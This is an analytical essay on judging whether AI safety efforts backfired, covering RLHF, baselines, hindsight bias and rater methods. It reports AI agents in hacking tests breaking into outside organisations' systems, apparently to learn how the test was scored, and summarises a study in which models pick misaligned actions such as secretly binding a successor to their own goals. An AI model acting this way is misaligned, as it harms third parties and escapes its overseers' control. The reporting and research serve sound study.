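He doesn't think work on RLHF is automatically good. He writes that if this whole approach to safety turned out to be hopeless, that would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, because most of the benefits would be imaginary.

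### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

The main criticism of RLHF is that it made chatbots worth selling and so drew money into AI. Christiano replied that RLHF made little difference to revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that somebody would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially. In a later footnote, he guessed "wildly" that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

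Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released well before. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he thought was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also pointed out that the only other leading company to have built an RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

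Christiano thought other factors mattered more. ChatGPT was easy for the public to use, it was set up for conversation, and people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He expected people to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

He also suspected that credits assigned this way would add up to far more than the total. If ChatGPT gets $10 billion, the same reasoning would give large sums to GPT-3, to better chips and to decisions at Google. On reflection, he partly defended Habryka's figure. If investment varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of their effects add up to the variance (100 × 10² = 100²).

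Once Habryka and Christiano compared numbers, their views were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |

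Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. He worried more about the number of companies that joined the race, but neither of them estimated its effect in weeks.

The evidence about how much RLHF contributed is mixed. OpenAI had trained one version of its model with imitation and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a modest improvement. Microsoft then released a chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, that insulted and threatened its users. Habryka took this as a sign that imitation could not replace RLHF, but another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

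Ngo adds two pieces of evidence in *What just happened?*. The first is OpenAI's 2022 report that its raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model to those of a model more than 100 times larger, which Ngo takes to have been trained by imitation. But as Beth Barnes pointed out to him, OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the same raters, so the result may overstate RLHF's advantage. The second is a statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, that RLHF was necessary "to build a real chatbot".

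According to Ngo's history, ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Some researchers joined the WebGPT project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. This also complicates the argument about credit, because attributing all of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF and all of it again to WebGPT would count the effect twice.

### Faster now or faster later

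Christiano also defended RLHF on the grounds that, even if it did speed up AI, holding back progress would only store it up for later. People would underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it, then spend a great deal in a hurry once they realised what it could do. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang. Christiano would rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the cheaper runs would leave much more room for a sudden increase in spending.

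Some invented dates show what the argument depends on. Suppose that without RLHF, AI would have become nearly dangerous in 2030 and fully dangerous in 2031. With RLHF it becomes nearly dangerous in 2028 but then advances more slowly, and reaches the dangerous stage in 2030. Counting from 2022, the world without RLHF has eight early years and one late year, and the world with it has six early years and two late ones. If safety researchers achieve w times as much in a late year as in an early one, RLHF helps when

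6 + 2w > 8 + w, which means w > 2

Christiano believes that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so his w is high.

Ngo disputes the assumption that early progress makes later progress slower. Usually, doing something sooner lets people do more afterwards. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up its own development gradually, which suggests that early gains compound. If AI became fully dangerous in 2029 in the example, RLHF would simply have removed two early years, whatever the value of w.

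Ngo also noticed that safety researchers had used the overhang argument to justify speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would hold AI back later. If people are working to remove every bottleneck, none will be left to slow the last stage. Many of the same researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve its own software very quickly without more hardware. Ngo doubts this will happen, but if it does, a shortage of chips won't hold progress back either.

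One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim, which is about how many months the world spends at each level of ability, not the date it gets there. That correction is fair, and the example above works that way, but it doesn't show that the last stage slows down. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and thinks most of Christiano's other arguments look solid in retrospect, also called the overhang arguments bad or half-baked.

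### One case, three baselines

Suppose we code RLHF by its effect on how well people can control AI systems at a given level of ability, which is close to what safety researchers were trying to improve. We judge that effect as of October 2026, count only safety, and code a speed-up of less than a month with no lasting gain in safety as "no effect". We still have to choose a baseline.

The first possibility is a world where Christiano's team never worked on RLHF but everyone else carried on. The harms and benefits are then only those of having RLHF slightly earlier. Christiano expected John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, to have done it or something equally good. If his guess of a few days is right, the intervention is coded "no effect". Habryka replies that replacements weren't obviously on the way, since no other company had a working system. Ngo's account shows that DeepMind did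 have one, for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Irving led that work after leaving OpenAI.

That detail suggests a wider baseline, in which nobody motivated by safety worked on RLHF at any company. When each team says that other safety researchers would have done the work anyway, every team can get a verdict of "no effect" even though together they changed a lot. For example, if three teams would each have produced the same advance, removing one makes no difference, but removing all three might delay the advance by a year.

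With this baseline, the full speed-up counts against RLHF, and everything learned from it counts in its favour. Marks thinks that today's models could easily have been worse, for example more willing to cause havoc, or useless for any task whose results nobody can check automatically, which would have included much safety research. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but puts most of that down to luck. Because they disagree about what produced today's models, the code is "contested".

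One could also compare RLHF with other work the same people could have done, such as safety research that didn't improve any product. This sets a higher standard, because researchers must have learned more from RLHF than they would have from the other work. Two commenters argued about this comparison for the whole field. One expected AI to be safer at today's level of ability if all safety researchers had refused to make it more capable. The other agreed that a field that did only safety work would "of course" look better by this measure, but denied that this showed the actual field had made safety worse. Whether the comparison applies to RLHF depends on what else was worth doing in 2017. Christiano and Marks both think researchers had to try the simple method first, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether methods like debate added anything.

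| Baseline | Speed-up that counts against RLHF | Safety gains that count for it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's team never works on it | A few days | The same lessons, slightly earlier | No effect |
| No safety researcher works on it | Weeks, possibly much more | Everything RLHF taught, and better-behaved models | Contested |
| The same people do other safety research | Weeks, possibly much more | Only what the other research wouldn't have provided | Negative, unless that research needed RLHF first |

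Changing the other choices also changes the verdict. If the outcome is the chance of an eventual catastrophe, every row is coded "too early". If V also includes the value of earlier medical advances, the speed-up is partly a benefit.

The right baseline depends on what the verdict is for. A person deciding whether to take one job needs the first baseline, while a funder deciding whether to support a whole kind of research needs one that removes all research of that kind. Ngo recommends that even individuals assume they are choosing on behalf of many people, because others copy them and think as they do. A critic took the same idea in the opposite direction, arguing that if everyone who worried about AI left the companies, the people who stayed to build it would be those who didn't worry.

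### Producing the opposite of one's goals

Ngo avoids most of this in *What just happened?*. He doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad, because he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably on that scale. He is confident of the narrower claim that people produced the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls pessimization. He concludes that neither these people nor a community that fails to hold them to account can be trusted with great power.

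This test is attractive because a coder can look up what the advocates said they wanted and check whether it went up or down, without having to estimate the value of the whole future. It works well for Scared Straight, a program of prison visits that was meant to reduce teenage crime but increased it.

Judging interventions by their stated goals works less well for AI safety, partly because the goals are harder to find. Ngo describes the field's plan as advancing alignment (making AI do what people intend) faster than capabilities, but adds that this plan barely guided the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano's goal for RLHF was to prepare the way for better methods of supervision. Ngo complains that, to a first approximation, the next method never arrived. If he is right, RLHF failed to reach its stated goal, but it didn't produce the opposite. Ngo also regrets that Dario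 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, never publicly discussed his early intention that the company wouldn't advance the frontier, because people could have challenged him when that changed. A count based on stated goals can't include an intention like that.

The test also needs a baseline. One commenter thought that "pessimised" naturally means making something worse than if one had done nothing. By that standard, he argued, safety researchers haven't pessimised alignment, since it would be in a worse state if none of them had existed. He compared the charge to accusing effective altruists of pessimising animal welfare because some of them chose to work on other causes. His opponent wanted to compare the field with readily available and fairly obvious strategies, such as staying out of the AI companies, and found the charge against safety researchers plausible.

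When commenters pressed Ngo to estimate the harm, he said his point was a different one, about the loose guesses people used to justify their projects. He would treat such guesses as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown integrity in other ways. That may be sound advice about whom to trust, but it judges how people reasoned, and someone can reason badly and still do good. Marks accepted that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. He wanted Ngo to establish whether they had.

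A coder can record the stated goal and whether the intervention reached, missed or reversed it, in a separate column from the verdict on the sign of its effect. A reversed goal is strong evidence of a backfire when that goal was the whole point, as in crime prevention. It is weaker evidence when the goal was a step towards something else, or when the advocates had accepted the setback in advance.

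Factual claims are easier to settle than baselines. Ngo wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a 2020 paper showing how predictably language models improve with scale. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. He also proposes that people name the beliefs a decision depends on and say so publicly when events disprove them, which would give later coders more questions that are easy to settle.

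### Text about dangerous AI

Researchers can directly test one alleged harm of awareness-raising. Language models learn by predicting text, including many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from these that AI systems deceive people, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it small by current standards. The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

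- Unfiltered: about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly ordinary web text.
- Filtered: the same, but without the documents that a list of blocked terms flagged as being about AI or about hostile non-human minds. The list flagged about 9 per cent of the main training text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- Extra misaligned text: the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AI systems choose the harmful option.
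- Extra aligned text: the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AI systems choose the good option.

To test the models, the team told each one that it was an AI assistant, put it in a risky situation and offered it two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 were based on articles and similar material, and the team had written artificial documents about matching situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the added text.

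| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned text | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned text | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model chose the misaligned action much less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to make models more likely to choose it. The extra misaligned text raised the rate by six points on the article questions and did not change it on the others. Adding good examples lowered the rate far more than removing bad ones did.

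These are raw models, though, and companies train models further before releasing them. After Tice and colleagues gave all four the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, the model with extra misaligned text made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. However, some of the other ways they tried of adding misaligned text left the finished model worse. The model with extra aligned text still did better than the unfiltered one. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

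This study comes close to what a coder would want. The outcome, baseline and values are clear, and the comparison is fair because the researchers controlled what each model read. But the result still depends on when one measures it. The extra misaligned text has a negative effect after the first stage of training and a positive effect by the end.

The study doesn't settle whether awareness-raising backfired. The filter removed science fiction and neutral reporting along with warnings from safety researchers, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point gap on the article questions comes from the warnings. Plenty of stories about murderous computers would exist without an AI safety movement. A more direct experiment would remove only the movement's own writing. The study also tested a small model on hypothetical choices, and the rates may differ for larger models carrying out real tasks. Using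 aligned text as a remedy seems to do little damage to general ability, since it lowered the average score across seven tests by at most four percentage points. If developers adopt it, harm through this channel might be brief.

More importantly, the experiment tests only one of several ways awareness-raising could have had an effect. It can't show whether early warnings about AI led people to found companies, or what good the warnings did by drawing researchers into safety. A coder could record the effect of existing AI writing on raw models as "negative" and still have to code awareness-raising as a whole as "contested" or "too early".

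### An incident and a broken promise

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

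Companies run such tests partly to find out what a model can do before they release it, but these tests damaged outsiders. They look like a clear backfire, though they are only a few runs within the intervention that people recommend, which is testing models for dangerous abilities. Judging that intervention also requires counting what the incidents led to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced a halt to external hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in some riskier training.

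It is also hard to judge what would have happened without the tests. The same models might have reached customers before anyone knew how they behaved, or they might never have met a situation that led them to break into anything. A coder can record the incidents as documented harm to particular organisations and perhaps code those runs "negative", but the code for testing in general is "too early" as of October 2026.

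The other event is Anthropic's withdrawal of a pledge in its responsible scaling policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company replaced the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

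Anthropic's pledge was meant to hold when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic gave it up because of competition, so it failed at its stated goal. To code it as a backfire, the coder would need evidence that the world did worse than it would have if Anthropic had never made the pledge. This could plausibly have happened. Legislators may have put off binding rules because companies seemed to be restraining themselves, or researchers may have joined Anthropic because of the promise and then helped it build stronger models. Either would leave evidence, such as a speech that cites company policies as a reason to wait, or an employee's statement about why they joined.

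There may have been benefits too. Other companies adopted similar policies, although often weaker ones. In August, after it had dropped the pledge, Anthropic announced a pause in riskier training. The company could have kept habits it formed under the pledge, or it could have paused without ever making one. Until someone documents one of the harmful effects, the code is "no effect", with a note that the goal was missed.

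## Scoring the sign with independent raters and surveys

So far, one hypothetical coder has found the old claims, chosen the baseline and given the verdict. Knowing how the project ended could bias that coder's judgment of how confident its backers were, and knowing their confidence could bias the verdict. Two separate panels, one for each judgment, can avoid most of this bias.

### Two panels with different documents

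The strength panel rates how strongly people recommended each intervention, and the sign panel judges whether it did good or harm. The panels don't meet until both have finished.

| | Strength panel | Sign panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Announcements, grant pages, letters and criticism written before the outcome | Evidence of what happened, and arguments about what would have happened otherwise |
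| Doesn't see | Anything later and, where possible, names | What the backers promised and how sure they were |
| Records | Pass or fail on each test of the claim's strength | A sign verdict for each baseline, with a probability |
| Suitable raters | Careful readers from outside the field | People who know the subject but have no stake in the case |

The person who compiles the documents will know the outcomes, and so may pick the most boastful paragraph for a project that later went wrong. The compiler should therefore follow a written rule, such as including every document that a fixed search finds up to a fixed date.

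Raters may recognise a case even after its names are replaced. Anyone who reads about a non-profit founded in December 2015 to share its AI research will probably think of OpenAI. So after coding each case, the raters should write down whether they recognised it and what they believe became of it. If those who recognised the cases coded the claims differently from those who didn't, the compiler should tell readers that the hiding failed. Removing names also removes information the raters need, such as whether the speaker stood to gain, so the compiler can replace a name with a description such as "a co-founder who would run the organisation".

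The panel that scores the sign has to see each intervention's outcomes, but it can be kept from seeing what was promised. This matters because a failure may look worse to raters who know that success was confidently promised.

### Why the strength panel shouldn't know the ending

The main evidence for hiding outcomes comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), he describes giving students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

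One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as true, so three of these groups were told a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

On average, students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. Fischhoff ran the test six times using four events, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an ending as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the effect on the odds was greatest for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

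The students also rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. A coder who knows how a project turned out could easily treat its founders' hedges the same way, finding them significant if it failed and skipping over them if it succeeded.

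Fischhoff then had a new set of students read the endings but answer as they would have without them. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, not significantly less than before. Others had to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered, and they overestimated the probability those students gave it by 8.7 points. That task is very close to the strength panel's, which is to work out what well-informed people thought at the time.

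He also mentions a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. This is another reason to rely on documents rather than on what advocates now remember about 2015.

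Later studies mostly support the effect, but their estimates of its size vary. They usually report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 results from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it do. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That corresponds to a d of about 0.35, close to the later estimate.

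FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size of d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference, and its combined effect across all comparisons was only d = 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression, and its result is reported in almost the same words, so the two may share data.

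The bias among people coding AI safety claims could therefore be modest. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Both findings suggest a smaller bias here than in the average experiment.

Warning the coders about hindsight bias would be easier, but it doesn't seem to work. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect. It suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time may help, which is roughly what a packet of dated documents does. Later histories could make the bias worse, since *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight in written texts,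 found that reading an article distorted by hindsight can increase the reader's own bias.

### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look as if people should have seen it coming. Outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the decision-maker could not have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of their experiments, which had only 20 participants, with 692 people recruited online.

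The participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The versions of the story differed in whether the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded or failed. Participants saw one version and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct).

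The same decision received an average rating of 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect size (d) was 0.77 when the patient had decided and 1.10 when the physician had. The 1988 figures for the same situations were 0.21 and 0.53, but the two sets are hard to compare because each original participant judged every version, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

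In the replication, the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision also rated the successful decision higher, 1.71 against 0.96. Agreeing with the principle evidently doesn't stop people from breaking it, though the group is small and the estimate is imprecise. Neither study included people who read no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The replication also used only one medical story.

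A single coder who knows how each intervention turned out could change the backfire rate without being dishonest. Suppose 30 of 60 sampled interventions really were presented as robustly positive, and three of those 30 backfired, a rate of 10 per cent. If knowing the outcomes leads the coder to see overconfidence in the announcements of two more projects that backfired, and to include them, the rate becomes 5 in 32, or 16 per cent. If the coder instead notices every hedge in the announcements of projects that backfired, and excludes two of the original three, the rate becomes 1 in 28, or 4 per cent.

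Knowing the outcome may also lead the sign panel to underestimate an intervention's effect, good or bad, and give too many verdicts of "no effect". If what happened comes to seem inevitable, raters will tend to think it would have happened without the intervention too. This is an inference from Fischhoff's result and may be wrong for experts who know the history well. An easy precaution is to have raters describe, before they give a verdict, the most plausible way events could have gone without the intervention.

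### Volunteers who scored Ray Kurzweil

AI has at least one good example of outsiders scoring someone's predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made many predictions about 2009 and later. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk, wanted a more reliable score for them than those he had found online. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he reports that he first graded ten predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers to assess all 172 statements he had extracted about 2009.

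The volunteers used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Separately, a colleague set up the same task on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points.

| Who scored the predictions for 2009 | Number scored | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on one count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, on another count | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | up to 172 each | 42% true or weakly true |
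| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% true or weakly true |

Kurzweil rated his predictions as much more accurate than the volunteers did, and commenters under Armstrong's post suggested several reasons. Kurzweil was naturally more charitable to his own vague sentences. He may also have believed that new technologies were more widespread than they were, while the volunteers may not have known about some that existed. He also divided the text into predictions differently, which affects the score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one scorer might count four errors and another might count one.

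Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered why something as trivial as the second half had earned a point. Splitting the sentence into two predictions changes its score from wrong to half right.

The two independent groups also differed from each other by 12 points. Armstrong gave each volunteer a list of statements in random order, so someone who scored only ten had scored a random ten. On Youtopia, people chose which statements to score. That could explain part of the difference, as could the kind of people who used each site.

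In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24 per cent of the verdicts were true or weakly true and more than half were plainly false. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false, including the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected in front of the eyes. Raters of AI safety interventions will probably also agree most easily on spectacular failures.

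Scoring one's own predictions has some value if they are dated and precise. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, each with a date, some as far off as 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reports on how they were doing. Because the predictions are dated, anyone can check his scores. The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also graded their own predictions in 2026. Outsiders could regrade those too, and Kurzweil's case suggests they should.

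Self-scoring is harder to check for interventions than for predictions, because nobody in 2015 wrote down what would count as having done harm. But the people who ran a project know things that outsiders don't. A reasonable compromise is to let the sign panel give its verdicts first, then show it the strongest short case from a supporter and from a critic, and record whether any verdict changes. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed something similar, showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many marks they revised.

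### The codebook and the pilot

The codebook is the document that tells raters how to apply each code. Armstrong published his instructions in the companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, and they are a good model because they deal with the cases people argue about. Raters had to:

- give Kurzweil two extra years, so that a prediction for 2009 still counted if it came true by 2011;
- decide what words like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999;
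- give no benefit of the doubt to an ambiguous statement;
- judge each statement alone, ignoring its neighbours;
- mark an obvious prediction true if it was true.

He warned them about hindsight with an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall". It now seems to describe the attacks of September 2001, but someone reading it before then might have thought of two failing institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Coders matching an old warning to a later harm may also be tempted to read the warning as more specific than it was.

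The sign panel's codebook needs a definition, a clear example and a near miss for each verdict. Raters could code an intervention as "negative" when the documents show that some danger grew or someone was worse off, and the panel thinks this would not have happened under the baseline. A clear example is Scared Straight, a program of prison visits that increased crime. A near miss is a project that failed to reach its goal but did no harm.

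The work then goes in this order:

1. Two people draft the codebook and try it on about 20 cases that will not be in the final sample. Some of these should be suspected backfires, or the pilot will never test the code that matters most.
2. They compare answers, rewrite the entries that caused trouble and try again on new cases. When the changes stop mattering, they freeze the codebook and publish it.
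3. Two raters on each panel code every case in the sample independently, each in a different random order.
4. The organisers calculate agreement from these first codes, before anyone discusses them.
5. The raters discuss each disagreement. If one of them missed a document or misread a rule, that person corrects the code, and the log keeps the original.
6. If they still disagree, a third rater who played no part in designing the study decides about the strength of the claim.

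The last step differs for the sign panel. If its two raters still disagree, they should code the case "contested", because having a third person break the tie would make a disputed sign look certain. But the raters must complete the fifth step first, or "contested" will also include disagreements caused by carelessness.

The organisers should either pay raters or recruit more than they need. Only nine of the 18 people who volunteered for Armstrong did any work, and those nine assessed between ten and 172 statements each.

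### Why 94 per cent agreement can be poor

Suppose two raters each judge 100 interventions. Each marks five as having backfired, and they agree on two of those.

| | Second rater: backfired | Second rater: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: backfired | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First rater: did not | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 cases, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked five cases at random would also agree most of the time, simply because neither would have picked most of the list. Cohen's kappa, devised by the same Jacob Cohen as d, allows for this:

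κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each rater uses each code. By chance both raters would say "backfired" in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and "did not" in 0.95 × 0.95, so

p_e = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These raters would agree on 90.5 per cent of cases by chance, and they actually agreed on 94 per cent. That is 3.5 of the 9.5 points available above chance, so kappa is about 0.37. If each had marked 50 cases and they had still agreed on 94, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.88.

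Some people regard the low figure as a defect of kappa, and statisticians have proposed alternatives that behave differently when a code is rare. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in another way, is 0.93 for the same table. Another version, which sets chance agreement at one half, gives 0.88. Krippendorff's alpha can handle several raters and missing answers, but here it gives about 0.37 again.

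For a backfire count, the more useful statistic is agreement on the backfires themselves:

positive agreement = (2 × 2) / (5 + 5) = 40%

The same calculation for "did not backfire" gives 184 / 190, or 97 per cent. AC1 is high because the raters agree about the 92 cases that neither suspects. But B depends on the other eight cases. It would be two if both raters had to agree that a case backfired, and eight if one rater were enough. Anyone reporting such a study should print the whole table so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

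Kappa is also very unstable here. If the raters had shared three of their five backfires, it would have been 0.58, and if they had shared one, 0.16. A separate exercise with extra suspected backfires added, say 20 in 50, could give a steadier estimate of how consistently raters recognise a backfire, as long as they aren't told how many there are. The added cases can't go into the backfire rate, though, because they were chosen for their outcomes.

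### Language models as raters

A language model could apply a codebook to thousands of documents in a day, which is appealing because the medical counts took so long. It could search grant pages for phrases that express confidence, propose a code and quote the sentence behind it for a person to check. It can't easily serve on a panel that isn't supposed to know the outcome, because for most well-known AI safety projects its training text includes years of argument about whether they did harm. Removing the outcome from the packet wouldn't fix this.

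Three checks would show how serious this is:

- Give the model a packet with the names removed and ask what the project was and what became of it. If it answers correctly, it isn't blind to the outcome.
- Use a model whose training text ends before the outcome. This works for recent interventions but not for those of 2015, when no capable language model existed.
- Repeat Fischhoff's experiment on the model by adding true or false endings to the packets, and see whether its rating of the original claim moves. The same test would work for human raters.

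Two copies of one model are not independent raters, because they may agree almost perfectly by sharing the same mistakes. Models from different companies were also trained on much of the same text. A model might also favour the company that made it. Tice and colleagues found that the text about AI in a small model's training data changes the choices it makes, so a model's rating of awareness-raising could partly come from text that awareness-raising produced.

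Raw agreement is especially misleading as a test of a model. If a person marks five of 100 interventions as backfires, a model that marks none will match the person 95 per cent of the time, but its kappa will be zero.

### Whom to survey

A survey can gather more opinions than two panels can, but somebody has to choose the respondents. That choice is a second reference class problem, because different groups will give different answers and no group is clearly the right one.

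Most surveys of a field reach the people who work in it today, and those who decided the work was useless or harmful have often left. Suppose 200 people worked on AI safety in 2017 and 120 still do. If 20 per cent of those who stayed and 60 per cent of those who left think the field has done net harm, a survey of those who stayed would give 20 per cent, but a survey of all 200 would give 36 per cent (24 + 48 = 72 people).

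The larger group isn't necessarily better, since some people left because they fell out with a colleague or wanted a higher salary, and some who left in disappointment may judge harshly. But drawing respondents from a list made in 2017, for example of authors, grant recipients and conference speakers, at least avoids choosing them by what they later concluded. People who left will be harder to find, so organisers should report how many of them replied and how many of those who stayed did.

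Surveys should also include people outside the field, such as machine learning researchers, government officials and critics who never shared the worry about AI. They saw effects that insiders may have missed, such as whether the warnings put people off. There is no neutral way to weight these groups in an average, and reporting each group's results separately gives the reader more information. Respondents should declare any job, grant or investment connected with an intervention, and skip any interventions they worked on.

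### What to ask

"Was funding OpenAI a mistake?" is a poor question. It invites people to judge the decision by its result, it names no alternative, and the word "mistake" covers both waste and harm. A better version would be:

*Compare the world as of October 2026 with one in which Open Philanthropy had made no grant to OpenAI in 2017. How likely is it that people's ability to control AI systems of a given power is now better, about the same, or worse because of the grant? The three answers should add up to 100 per cent.*

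This fixes the outcome, the baseline and the date. The middle option avoids the ambiguity in Rob Wiblin's "60/40". Respondents also need an "I don't know enough to say" option, and the report should show how many chose it.

Asking experts for probabilities also preserves information that a yes-or-no vote loses. Suppose ten experts each think there is a 55 per cent chance that a project did harm. In a vote, all ten would say yes, and the result would look like a consensus even though each of them is nearly undecided. Now suppose that six of another ten are 95 per cent sure it did harm and four are 95 per cent sure it didn't. Their average is 59 per cent, close to the first group's 55, but these experts strongly disagree. So a report should show the spread of answers as well as the average.

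A survey shouldn't ask respondents how confident they were years ago, given what happened when people tried to recall their predictions about Nixon's trips.

### Interviews, votes and a missing survey

In 2024, the AI safety research organisation FAR AI published the closest thing to such a survey, *Big Picture AI Safety*, which describes 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which activity would reduce existential risk the most, and followed up with "Could this backfire in some way?" The interviewer also asked whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes.

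The participants gave varied answers, with no consensus. The commonest themes were:

- relying too much on theoretical arguments
- being too insular
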